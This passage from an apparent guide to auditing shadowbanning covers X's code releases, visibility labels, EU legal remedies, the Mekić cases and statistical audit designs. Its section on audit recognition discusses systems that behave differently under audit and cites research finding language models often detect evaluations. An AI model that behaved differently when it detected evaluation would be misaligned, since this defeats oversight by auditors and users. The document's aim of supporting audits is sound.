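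A ranked feed can also change the baseline by influencing whom people follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute had shown this in a simulation, and Gauthier and colleagues found it among real users. Among participants who started with the chronological feed, seven weeks of the ranked feed led some to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of participants who stayed with the chronological setting. The researchers found no such difference before the experiment.

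The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it follows a simple rule that anyone can check. Users could also choose it, as Milli and colleagues point out, so the comparison measures the effect of a real choice. But the exposure an author gets in a chronological feed isn't necessarily the exposure they deserve.

The baseline is more useful for comparing groups of viewers. Suppose an author's amplification is −60% among journalists and −20% among other followers. Relative to their chronological feeds, journalists see the author half as often as other followers do (0.4 ÷ 0.8). The author posts equally often for both groups, so posting frequency alone is less likely to explain the gap. Journalists may follow more accounts or be less interested in this author, so a control author with similar followers is still necessary.

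Researchers must now check that the baseline is chronological. In November 2025, X began ranking the Following feed with Grok, its AI model. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* quotes Musk as saying that users could still choose the unfiltered chronological version. Social Media Today noted that neither of X's main feeds was chronological by default after the change. In February 2026, a PiunikaWeb reporter could not find the chronological option on an Android phone, even after updating the app.

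Anyone who compares For You with Following at its default setting may therefore be comparing two ranked feeds, and an author whom both feeds demote equally would appear unaffected. The extension should select the chronological setting where it exists, save each post's time, and confirm that the posts run from newest to oldest. For reposts, it should use the time of the repost, because a recently shared old post can otherwise make a chronological feed look ranked.

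## What platforms disclose and what can be demanded by law

Outside tests can measure a gap in exposure, but the platform's records are more likely to reveal the cause. X publishes some of its code and shows users some of the labels on their posts. In the EU, users and researchers have a legal right to some of the records that platforms keep private.

### X's code releases

On 10 January 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish all the code that determines which posts X recommends, and to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on the changes. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported the first release ten days later. On that schedule, seven updates would have followed by early August. X's major updates came on 15 May and 13 August.

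| Release | What X published | What X withheld |
|---|---|---|
| January | The steps that gather, score and filter posts | The weights in the score, the trained model and its training data |
| May | A version that outsiders can run, with a small demonstration model | The model X uses in production |
| August | The code and labels that affect visibility | The production model, the prompts for X's AI classifiers and some rules |

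By August, X had also published the scoring weights, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository. The guide notes that X had replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99, so readers can see that a cutoff exists but not its value. X also left out the prompts, which are the instructions it gives to the language models that classify posts. onyxdigital found a comment in the code explaining that X did this to make the system harder to game.

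Several researchers think the releases are of little use for audits. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called the January code "redacted". X's 2023 code included the weights, which counted a reply as much as 27 reposts, but X left them out in January 2026 "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks, pointed out that outsiders had the algorithm's code but not the model it needs to run. The August release addressed only the objection about the weights.

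The missing model matters because, as Gregor Wiedemann argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a bias can arise in training without appearing in the code. He also says that X's model has learned to favor the angry content that right-wing populists produce. That is plausible, but no one can confirm or refute it from the published code.

X justifies the releases by arguing that people should be able to find out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach". Social Media Today reported that Keith Coleman, an X vice president, suggested users give the code and their own account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts. This could help users find a rule that applies to their posts, but it can't reproduce the score, which depends on the production model and each viewer's history.

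X's published code is still useful for designing an outside test. According to Engadget, the January version drops posts more than a day old, whereas the limit in the 2025 code was 48 hours. An auditor who used the old limit would count people who opened the app too late to receive the post and so underestimate the exposure rate. But nobody outside X can confirm that its servers run the published code, so the auditor should check a limit like this with ordinary posts before relying on it.

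### What a visibility label proves

X released its label report, Under the Hood, along with the August code. It first tested the tool on a random group of accounts. By the end of October, both free and paying users could get a report if they met the age and activity rules, according to popculturenews.

Roboin Blog downloaded the July report, which X had generated on 8 August, as a file in JSON, a format designed for software. The report listed labels on the account separately from labels on posts. The notices about local laws that X added in September also name the country that requested the restriction, according to Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026).

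The report originally gave only an aggregate count. X now identifies the labeled posts, but only if fewer than 5% of the author's posts that month have the same label. An author needs at least 41 posts in the month to see two with the same label, and 101 to see five. The accounts with the highest share of labeled posts therefore get the least detail. If X labeled everything an author wrote about a protest, the author would probably get only a total.

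A label shows that X's system marked the post and what effect X says this has, but not whether the label was correct or how many views the post lost. A post loses very few views from a label that hides it from strangers if X would hardly have recommended it to them anyway.

X could also apply a label only for certain viewers. onyxdigital found that X's code for labels includes one field for the countries where a label applies and another for particular viewers. onyxdigital did not establish whether X uses the viewer field, and has asked the company. The July report had no entry for that field, so an author who found such a label would not have known that it affected only some readers.

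A missing label is weaker evidence than a visible one, partly because onyxdigital found an exemption in the code for replies that covers government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score. Only X knows how often it demotes these accounts' replies without a label.

A more common reason is that the ranking model can give a post a low score without any rule or label. Suppose that likes have a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10, and that a post needs a score of 0.05 to appear in a feed. The model predicts a 3% chance that an ordinary reader will like the post and a 0.4% chance that they will reply. For a journalist, it predicts 1% and 0.2%:

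ordinary reader: 0.03 × 1 + 0.004 × 10 = 0.07

journalist: 0.01 × 1 + 0.002 × 10 = 0.03

Suppose X shows an author's post to ordinary readers but not to journalists. Journalists may be less interested in it, in which case there is no suppression. But X may once have applied a label that hid the author from journalists, and its recommendation model may have learned from the months when few of them could respond. The old restriction would then keep reducing the author's reach after X removed the label, and a report listing no labels would be accurate.

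### Status tools on other platforms

Several large platforms have status tools. Instagram has an Account Status page. TikTok tells creators when a video is ineligible for the For You feed and lets them appeal. YouTube Studio lists strikes, age restrictions and advertising limits. X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code.

YouTube Studio also reports impressions, the number of times YouTube showed a video's thumbnail to viewers, and breaks them down by where the thumbnail appeared. Impressions are more useful than view counts for detecting demotion because they separate a fall in exposure from a fall in clicks. Like view counts, though, they are totals across viewers.

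A platform's explanations can also be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of accounts that had never commented on TikTok. For 34% of the videos it showed them, TikTok's explanation was "You commented on similar videos". An author should therefore treat a status page as one piece of evidence and test it where possible.

### Asking for reasons and appealing in the EU

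The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a sequence of steps for challenging a restriction.

1. **Ask for a statement of reasons.** Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post's visibility because the post is illegal or breaks its terms must tell the author and explain why. The statement must describe the restriction, its duration and territory, the facts behind it, whether software was involved, the legal or contractual ground, and how to appeal. The author shouldn't have to ask, but a written request creates a record.
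2. **Complain to the platform.** Article 20 requires large platforms to accept free complaints for at least six months after they inform the user of the decision. Software alone can't decide the complaint. If the platform never told the author about the restriction, the six months have arguably not begun.
3. **Go to a dispute settlement body.** Under Article 21, the author can take the case to a body certified by a national regulator. It costs the user little or nothing and normally takes up to 90 days. The result does not bind the platform, and the author can still sue.

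According to the DSA's preamble, the visibility restrictions covered by Article 17 include demotion and shadowbans. But Article 17 does not cover a post that ranks low only because the model predicts little interest in it, since the platform hasn't judged the post illegal or in breach of its terms. It also has an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. For ordinary ranking, Article 27 requires only a description of the system's main parameters.

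These rights are hard to use against a restriction that the platform denies. Leerssen (2024) notes in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that users can demonstrate an exclusion from search with a few queries, while demotion in a feed is much harder to prove in court. A user's request should therefore name the post, the dates and the part of the platform where it was missing, and ask whether the platform restricted the post's visibility there, so that a general description of the algorithm would not answer it.

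### Mekić v. X

A request for personal data can reveal records that a statement of reasons leaves out. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. If software alone made a decision that significantly affects them, they can also ask about the logic behind it. The company normally has one month to reply, with up to two more months for complex requests.

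Danny Mekić, an Amsterdam legal academic with about 20,000 followers, used both laws against X. On 11 October 2023 he posted a criticism of an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's software flagged the post, which included the Dutch word for child pornography, and hid his account and posts from search. X didn't tell him, and he found out when other users could not find him.

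Mekić requested his data two days later, asking about the search ban, any blacklists, and who had restricted his account and why. On 16 October, X reviewed the restriction, found it unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. In November it answered his request by pointing him to its privacy policy. X did not identify the post that had triggered the restriction until January 2024, after he had gone to court.

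The Amsterdam District Court decided the data case on 4 July 2024 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X argued that its decision about Mekić's account was not automated, because people had set the parameters of the detection system. The court rejected this argument because no person had taken part in the decision itself. It found that the decision could significantly affect Mekić, partly because he used the account to promote his work.

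The court ordered X to explain the factors behind the decision and to provide:

- the other personal data it held about Mekić, and the identity of anyone who had received it
- his "reputation scores" and labels
- his records in Guano, an internal system that lists every action taken on an account in chronological order.

X would have to pay €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. It had invoked trade secrets, but too generally to justify withholding the data. The court also found X's standard data archive insufficient because it seemed to cover the user's actions rather than what X had done with the user's data.

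Mekić also asked for disclosure about a blacklist, but the court refused to order it because he had not shown that he was on one. The court added that the GDPR gave him no right to the algorithm that had flagged his post, though he had not requested it.

The next day, the same court ruled on Mekić's DSA claim. According to Leerssen, X argued that removing an account from search fell outside Article 17 and that explaining every restriction would be disproportionate. The court rejected both arguments and held that X should have given its reasons without being asked. It awarded him $1.87, a share of his subscription fee. It did not order a new explanation, because X had provided one during the case.

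X appealed the data ruling and lost on 14 April 2026. Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that X had invoked trade secrets to withhold large parts of its internal moderation notes. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion by the Amsterdam academics Irion, Leerssen and Metikos, had argued that disclosure posed only a limited risk of helping people evade moderation.

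In June, the Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament that the appeal ruling took effect immediately (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). She interpreted it as allowing companies to refuse access only in exceptional circumstances, but left enforcement to the parties. The restriction had lasted five days, and the ruling came 30 months after Mekić's request.

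Damages can be much higher than $1.87. In June 2024, a Belgian appeal court found that Meta's undisclosed restrictions on the politician Tom Vandendriessche had broken the GDPR's rules on automated decisions (BDK Advokati, *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*). Leerssen puts the damages at €27,279.03.

An author's data request is of limited use for detecting personalized suppression because it covers only the author's account, and the record of what a follower received is the follower's personal data. Followers would have to ask the platform themselves which of the author's posts it had shown them and when. Ten journalists who did so could fill in ten columns of the exposure table. Neither court case tested such a request. The platform may no longer have the data, so followers should ask soon after the posts in question.

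### Researcher access and enforcement

Article 40 of the DSA could give researchers the most direct evidence. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator for access to non-public data. The Irish regulator makes the final decision for X, Meta and TikTok. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, so one author's complaint would not qualify by itself.

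If the regulator approves the application, it asks the platform for the data. The platform has 15 days to request a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. To study personalized suppression, researchers could request the number of eligible viewers and exposures for a sample of posts, broken down by viewer type, along with the labels and scores at each step. They could then calculate exposure rates without recruiting donors or running puppets.

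Enforcement has begun, but it has not yet established how recommenders treat individual authors. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to data. According to onyxdigital, the Commission extended a separate investigation of X in January 2026 to cover how the company manages the risks of its recommender system. That investigation was still open in August.

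The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for annual independent audits. Solarova and colleagues examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors used an assurance standard based on financial auditing, under which they inspect documents, interview staff and check whether controls work at a particular moment. Solarova and colleagues found inconsistent methods and little technical depth on AI systems. They recommend adding tests that simulate users, similar to the sock-puppet audits described earlier.

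A Dutch court case has made it easier for auditors to compare Meta's personalized feeds with a baseline. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued to make Meta let users choose feeds that are not based on profiling. The Star's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reported that an appeal court upheld the group's victory in March 2026. The court also raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*. The ruling applies only to users in the Netherlands, and Meta said it would contest the matter in full proceedings.

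### What users can demand in the UK and the US

UK users can make a similar request for their personal data under the UK GDPR. The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to accept complaints from users who think automated tools have made their content less visible in a way that breaches the terms of service. It doesn't give users a general right to a statement of reasons when their content is demoted.

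US users have no comparable federal right. California residents can ask large companies for the personal information held about them, including inferences. This could reveal a label or score attached to an account, but the law doesn't require the platform to explain why it demoted a post. Elsewhere in the US, most users depend on what the platform offers voluntarily.

### Checking a disclosure against an outside test

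An author should run the outside test before opening the platform's report, because knowing which posts have labels could influence how they read unclear results. The two sources can then agree or conflict:

| Outside test | A label or stated reason | No label or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in exposure | The restriction may explain the gap. Compare the gap with the stated effect. | Learned ranking, an undisclosed restriction or a flaw in the test |
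| No gap | The label had little effect, or the test was too small or covered the wrong surface | No sign of suppression within the limits of both sources |

Search tests are the easiest to compare with X's label report. Suppose an author publishes 50 posts in a month and searches for each one three times from unconnected accounts. Two posts are missing every time, and the next report lists the same two (4% of the 50) with a label that excludes them from search. If the report and the searches were unrelated, the chance of this match would be 1 in 1,225, so it is strong evidence that the label is real and that the search test works. If one of the missing posts has no label, the author can ask X about that post.

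An auditor can also test whether a label does only what the platform claims. The spam label in Roboin Blog's report is supposed to hide posts from recommendations to non-followers. If that is all it does, sock puppets that don't follow the author should never receive a labeled post in For You, and those that do should receive it about as often as a similar unlabeled post.

Testing the prediction about non-followers takes many puppets, because most posts reach few strangers. If an ordinary post reaches 2% of non-following puppets, it would take 149 independent puppets to bring the chance that all of them miss an unrestricted post below 5% (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049). Among followers, detecting a fall in reach from 30% to 15% would take about 118 puppets in each group, as in the earlier calculation. Such a fall would suggest that the label does more than X states, or that something else also reduced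 the post's reach.

If the test finds a gap that the report doesn't explain, an EU user can send the platform the results with a request for reasons and personal data. Dated screenshots and searches make a general denial less convincing. X denied using reputation scores and labels, but the Amsterdam court didn't believe the denial because Mekić had produced images of labels on accounts. He lost on his claim about a blacklist, for which he had little more than press reports and his own suspicion.

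## How the methods hold up against more capable AI curators

Label reports and search tests work best when a platform uses written rules to restrict posts. Large platforms now use trained models for many of these decisions, which changes what an outside test can find.

### What platforms use in late 2026

X ranks the For You feed with a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from its language model Grok-1. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so the model estimates relevance from what each viewer has liked, replied to and shared.

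The ranking model may not process a post's words. *x-algo*, which combines an analysis of the May 2026 code with a tool for gaining followers, describes a model that uses coded identifiers for posts, authors and users, along with records of who engaged with what. Separate Grok-based classifiers assess posts' content and assign quality scores and topic tags. A post can therefore lose reach because the ranking model predicts that a viewer won't respond to it, or because a classifier marks its content as a problem.

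*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists several written rules that remain in the August code. One cuts the score of each further post by the same author in one feed, to as little as a quarter.

Other platforms are moving the same way. According to Bekavac and Mayer, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Google's *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting pretrained language models to choose candidate videos for YouTube. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou reported in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) that a single generative model was handling about a quarter of the requests in its main apps.

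None of these sources shows a platform using a language model to hide a particular author from particular readers. Such a system could do this, and outsiders would have trouble ruling it out.

### Suppression by meaning

Matched pairs of posts can expose a keyword filter fairly easily, but a classifier that assesses meaning would treat "the mayor took bribes" and "the mayor's favors had a price" alike. An author who tested both phrases would see both posts do badly, and might wrongly conclude that the platform had no problem with the subject.

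X's code contains parts of such a system. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 annotations that Grok could supply for each post, including a "slop" score and a political inclination. Four filters could remove posts that Grok classed as gore, adult content, spam or violence. All of this is off by default in the published code, and X's production settings are unknown. According to a code comment, the political label "does not affect the recommendations". Nothing in the release contradicts that, although the code can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received.

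Bekavac and Mayer also point out that the release doesn't define "slop", "spam" or "low quality". Grok makes these classifications and the code receives only the results, so an outsider can't tell whether angry but accurate criticism of a company would count as low quality.

Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) traces how a system in the August release detects coordinated spam in replies. A language model flags possible spam among the replies in a thread. Fixed checks then discard the result if, for instance, the model flagged only one reply or the person who started the thread has already answered the flagged account. If a detection passes these checks, the system sets the reply's score to zero and adds a label.

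The system skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. An author who runs the manual reply test in a thread started by a friend's small account would therefore never trigger the restriction, even if X was hiding their replies under every large account. The test has to take place in the kind of thread where the author noticed the problem.

To detect suppression by meaning, the author should vary the claim and not just the wording. Suppose they write six versions of each of five suspect claims, and do the same for five control claims that use similar vocabulary. That gives 30 suspect posts, but versions of one claim are likely to do similarly well or badly. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the earlier correction for clusters gives:

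design effect = 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.5

effective sample = 30 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 8.6

Thirty posts then provide less information than nine independent ones. Adding claims helps far more than adding versions of the same claims. Several versions are still useful because a language model can label the same post differently on different runs, as Bekavac and Mayer note.

### Decisions made for each viewer

The scoring weights X published in August gave a predicted like 0.5 and a predicted report −234. Users concluded that one report canceled 468 likes. According to Antipov, X added a note the next day explaining that the weights apply to the chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, and that the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

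Suppose the model predicts a 4% chance that an ordinary reader will like a post and a 1 in 50,000 chance that they will report it. For another reader, it predicts the same chance of a like but a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report. Counting only these two actions, the scores are:

ordinary reader: 0.04 × 0.5 − 0.00002 × 234 ≈ 0.015

other reader: 0.04 × 0.5 − 0.0001 × 234 ≈ −0.003

The post does well with the first reader and disappears for the second, who has never reported the author and may never do so. According to Antipov's description of X's notes, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reacting. If a hostile group reports an author, the author might lose reach among readers who resemble that group and keep it among other readers.

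Earlier rankers also made predictions for each viewer, but a more capable model can make finer distinctions, including between groups that have no name. For example, an auditor who compares journalists with other readers would miss a drop in exposure among people who had recently read about a certain lawsuit.

Testing many possible groups creates false positives. With 50 groups and a 5% threshold, an auditor should expect two or three significant gaps even if the platform treats every group alike. Dividing the threshold by 50 gives 0.1%, which raises z₁ in the earlier sample-size formula from 1.96 to 3.29:

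n per group = (3.29 + 0.84)² × 0.3375 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 256

The auditor now needs 256 viewers in each group instead of 118 to detect the same fall from 30% to 15%. It is more efficient to search one set of data for a suspicious group and then test only that group with new posts.

### How bans could shift opinion and look neutral

Chen and Zaman (2024), in *Shaping Opinions in Social Networks with Shadow Banning*, simulated what a platform could achieve by choosing which posts to hide from which followers. They gave each user an opinion on a numerical scale and let it move in response to posts from the accounts the user follows. In simplified notation:

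change in i's opinion = Σ (1 − hᵢⱼ) × rⱼ × f(opinion of j − opinion of i)

The sum covers every account j that user i follows. rⱼ is how often j posts, hᵢⱼ is the share of j's posts that the platform hides from i, and f describes how strongly a post pulls a reader towards its author's view. The platform chooses the values of h to reach a goal, such as raising the average opinion or increasing polarization. Because each h enters the equation linearly, the calculation remains manageable for large networks.

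In simulations on real network structures, these policies shifted opinions and could increase or reduce polarization. More troubling for auditors, a policy designed to push opinion in one direction could appear neutral.

Suppose a platform wants to move everyone to the right. It would hide posts by authors to the left of each reader, because those posts pull the reader left. It would even hide a conservative's posts from readers who are more conservative. Suppose also that each author has half their followers on either side, and that the platform shows readers 40% of posts from authors to their right and 20% from authors to their left. Every author then has an exposure rate of 30%, so an audit comparing exposure for left-wing and right-wing authors would find no difference.

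The bias would show up in pairs of authors and readers. An auditor with donated feeds could estimate each author's and reader's position, then compare how often readers are shown authors on one side of them with how often they are shown authors on the other. In this example, one rate would be twice the other.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the platform knows users' opinions reasonably well and that posts change those opinions as f describes. Real readers also learn things elsewhere, argue with posts and stop following people. Chen and Zaman took the network structures from real data but simulated the changes of opinion. Their work shows that balanced treatment of authors doesn't rule out manipulation of readers, but it is not evidence that any platform has tried such manipulation.

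### Restrictions without a label

X's treatment of paying users shows how a model can replace a readable rule. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 code, those multipliers are gone or no longer run. The checkmark is now an input to the ranking model, and the release doesn't show how much it affects an author's scores or even whether it raises them.

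The same could happen with a penalty, leaving no label to disclose. John Thickstun, the computer scientist who called X's January code "redacted", told Engadget that ranking decisions are becoming hidden even from the engineers who work on these systems. An employee could then honestly tell an author that no restriction existed, even though the author's reach had fallen for reasons nobody at the company had examined.

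Labels have not disappeared, though. In early December 2026, Mick reported that X had begun checking labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X's description of the label for replies reads "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." A post with this label stays visible but loses the points that replies would have earned it. Mick could not confirm that the last switch needed for this to take effect was on. If it is, a post that depends on discussion would lose much more than one that people mainly like.

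### Replies and reactions generated by AI

Authors have long treated replies as proof that a post reached somebody. That was reasonable when writing a relevant reply took a person's time. X now has a 30-day "llm slop" label for AI-written replies, according to Mick. Presumably X built it because these replies are common enough to be a nuisance.

Suppose an author's posts usually get 12 replies, nine from automated accounts that find posts by keyword search and three from people who saw them in a feed. If the platform cuts the author's reach in feeds by 80%, the expected number of replies falls only 20%, from 12 to 9.6. The author could easily mistake that for normal variation.

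A platform could go further and generate an audience itself. SocialAI, an app launched in 2024, does this openly by giving each user a following made up entirely of chatbots. A hidden version would work like the old bulletin-board ban but be harder to notice, because the banned user would still receive replies. There is no good evidence that a major platform does this to suppressed authors.

Authors should therefore count responses only from people they can identify, and ask them about the post outside the platform. The follower survey described earlier still works if authors confirm that each respondent is a real person.

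### What each method can still measure

Searches, logged-out checks and automated ban tests can still reveal a country block or a label that affects search, but they can't reveal a ranking score that differs between viewers. A study could therefore report fewer search bans each year while demotion by learned ranking models became more common.

A less obvious problem with view counts is that the baseline keeps changing. Mick recorded five values for the weight on "Not interested" between August and early December, from −43.2 to −55.72, a 29% increase in magnitude. In October, Elon Musk also announced two changes intended to make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. An author who compares September's views with November's would be comparing two different rankers. Control accounts measured over the same dates help if the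 changes affect them similarly. One recent change might not, because X now tries new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers only on strangers who read the post's language.

If the ranking model relies mainly on a user's past engagement, a sock puppet with one week of activity may be a poor substitute for a journalist's account with ten years of it. Randomized signals are still useful for finding out what the platform responds to, although the audit of X with language-model puppets could test this only on new accounts.

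According to X's notes, posts scored in the same batch cannot influence each other's predictions, so a puppet audit can include several test posts without one changing the model's score for another. The posts still compete in later steps, because X lowers repeated posts from one author and separates similar posts in the feed. An auditor should therefore publish matched test posts at different times.

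Donated feeds hold up best because they record what real people received, whatever the reason. The cause of a gap in exposure is harder to establish than it used to be, because it is less likely to be a written rule.

Disclosures need to include the labels an AI curator stored for the posts in question, as well as its prompts and model, because running the model again might not reproduce the original decision. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where code that runs depends on something X did not publish, including the Grok prompts and the definitions of its labels. Solarova and colleagues identify a related weakness in the official DSA audits, whose methods assume that a control that works today will keep working unless somebody deliberately changes it. That assumption doesn't fit a model that a company keeps retraining.

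| Method | Assumption at risk | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and logged-out checks | All strangers get the same result | Find country blocks and search labels |
| Asking followers | Respondents are real people | Compare known groups of viewers |
| Matched posts | Changing a word changes the classification | Test different claims, with controls |
| Automated ban tests | Restrictions are of known types | Estimate rates of search and reply bans |
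| View counts | The ranking is stable and the audience is human | Detect large drops relative to similar accounts |
| Sock puppets | A short history makes a realistic viewer | Measure responses to randomized signals |
| Donated feeds | A gap in exposure points to a rule | Measure exposure among real viewers |
| Disclosures | A restriction leaves a label or readable code | Confirm labels, if the platform stored them |

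### When a system can recognize an audit

All of these outside tests depend on the platform treating the auditor as it treats everyone else. A system that can detect an audit can behave differently during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this without advanced AI, using software that reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

*Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot, Trédan and colleagues, 2024) examines how much an auditor can learn if the platform only has to remain consistent with the answers it gave during the audit. The properties studied include demographic parity, which requires a system to give favorable decisions to two groups at the same rate.

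How well these methods hold up depends on how flexible the platform's model is. Suppose a platform hides every account below some follower count between 1 and 1,000. An auditor can find the cutoff with about ten well-chosen questions, because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, and then knows how the rule treats every account. If the model can instead fit any pattern of decisions, ten answers reveal only how it treats ten accounts.

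Godinot and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible models, no strategy for choosing questions can do better than random sampling. In their experiments on popular types of model, those with greater capacity were also harder to audit robustly. The proof applies to estimates of group differences in a model's decisions, and a feed is more complex, but large ranking models are clearly among the harder models to audit.

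Random sampling is still useful. With 400 randomly chosen viewers and an exposure rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. But the estimate applies to ordinary users only if the platform doesn't treat the sampled viewers differently, and more data can't correct the bias if it does.

*Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* (Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes a partial remedy. A platform that alters its answers to look fair will have to get some of them wrong. An auditor who already knows the correct answers for some cases can check whether the platform makes more errors on them than an honest model would. The paper shows that this knowledge must be private, since a platform could prepare for a public dataset. The method limits manipulation without eliminating it, and experiments on two standard datasets measured how much unfairness a platform could hide before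 the auditor detected it.

A feed has no correct answer to compare against, but donated records could play a similar role. Suppose an author's posts reach 28% of 200 audit accounts, while private records from 200 real followers show a rate of 12%. If each account contributes one independent observation, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

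The gap of 16 points is about four standard errors, so the audit accounts evidently don't represent real followers. The curator may be giving the audit accounts special treatment, or the real followers may have longer histories and more accounts competing for their attention. To check, the auditor could record both groups' exposure to a control author. If the followers' histories are the cause, the gap should be similar for that author.

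*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading language models could often distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. This isn't evidence that deployed recommenders can recognize audits. A chatbot receives a written scenario that may look artificial, whereas X's ranking model receives a history of clicks and likes and returns probabilities. A platform could use other software to identify suspicious accounts, as it does to fight spam, but to cheat an audit it would also have to treat those accounts differently.

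### What auditors gain from the same models

Language models also make audits cheaper. They can operate test accounts, as in the audits of X and TikTok, and sort hundreds of thousands of posts by topic. Researchers previously had to pay people to do this sorting or rely on keywords, which would miss much of the content affected by a restriction based on meaning.

The benefit may be greatest for reading code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code directly. The X repository they studied has roughly 615,000 lines. They used Anthropic's Claude models to locate definitions and trace references between files, then verified every claim about the code themselves. Mick also uses Claude to read each of X's releases, which lets an individual follow an update that changes 211 files.

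Verification is essential because published code may no longer be in use. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in old code that the 2025 system no longer runs. A language model asked whether X penalizes competitors' links could find the old filter for those links and answer yes.

Classification errors can also distort an exposure test. Suppose the true exposure rates are 30% for ordinary posts and 15% for critical ones, with equal numbers of each, and the auditor's classifier puts 10% of each kind in the wrong group. The measured rates become:

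ordinary: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 15% = 28.5%

critical: 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 30% = 16.5%

Random errors shrink the gap from 15 points to 12, so they tend to hide suppression. Errors that depend on a post's popularity or politics can create a gap where none exists. The auditor should label a random sample by hand, without knowing which posts reached whom, and report the error rate for each group. Using a model from a different company than the platform's also reduces the risk that both models will misclassify the same posts.

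### Testing AI assistants for omissions

An AI assistant that answers a question from a few web pages also selects what its user sees. If the assistant leaves out a page, the page's publisher has no view count to monitor and no followers to ask. Thickstun told Engadget that many of the problems researchers have found in social media recommenders appear very similarly in generative systems.

Bekavac and Mayer describe a case involving Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. In September 2026, a third party posted files online from a copy of the agent's system. The files contained a list of blocked addresses, labeled for the agent as a "safety blocklist", that included the websites of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. Copyright disputes or the publishers' own restrictions on AI companies might explain the blocking better than any wish to suppress news, but the label would mislead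 anyone who took it literally.

Outsiders can test for omissions without access to such files by asking matched questions repeatedly:

1. Choose questions that both the suspect source and a similar control source answer well, on pages that are publicly accessible. Fix the list before asking the assistant anything.
2. Ask each question several times in new conversations, in random order and over several days, with memory switched off.
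3. Record whether each answer cites the suspect source, the control source, both or neither, and save the full answer.
4. Calculate the omission rate for each source.

omission rate = answers that leave out the source ÷ answers to questions for which it was eligible

Suppose an auditor asks the assistant 40 questions ten times each. The suspect source is missing from 340 of the 400 answers (85%), and the control is missing from 260 (65%). The 400 answers aren't independent, because the assistant may retrieve the same pages each time it receives a question, so it is safer to use the question as the unit of analysis.

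The auditor can therefore count which source appears more often for each question. Suppose the control appears more often for 24 questions, the suspect source for eight, and they tie on the other eight. If the assistant treated both sources alike, each would be equally likely to come out ahead on each of the 32 untied questions. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then occur about 0.7% of the time.

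A low p-value would show that the assistant favors the control source, but the control might have clearer pages or rank higher in the search engine the assistant uses. The auditor can narrow down the cause by asking the assistant for the suspect source by name. If the assistant can't open the source's pages, either the assistant or the source is probably blocking access. If it opens and summarizes them, the omission occurs when it searches for sources or chooses among them.

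To test for personalized omission, the auditor runs the same questions from accounts that differ in one stored detail, such as the user's occupation. Suppose the assistant omits the suspect source from 90% of answers to journalists and the control source from 60%, while for other users the rates are 70% and 62%. The effect is:

(90 − 60) − (70 − 62) = 22 percentage points

Assistants can also cite a source but leave out its main point. An auditor can measure this by listing each article's main claims before requesting summaries, then counting how often each claim appears. For example, an assistant might cite an article in all ten summaries but include a company's denial in nine and the accusation in only four. Repeating the test with accusations against other companies would show whether the assistant favors this company or includes denials more often in general.

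## Checking delivery without trusting the platform

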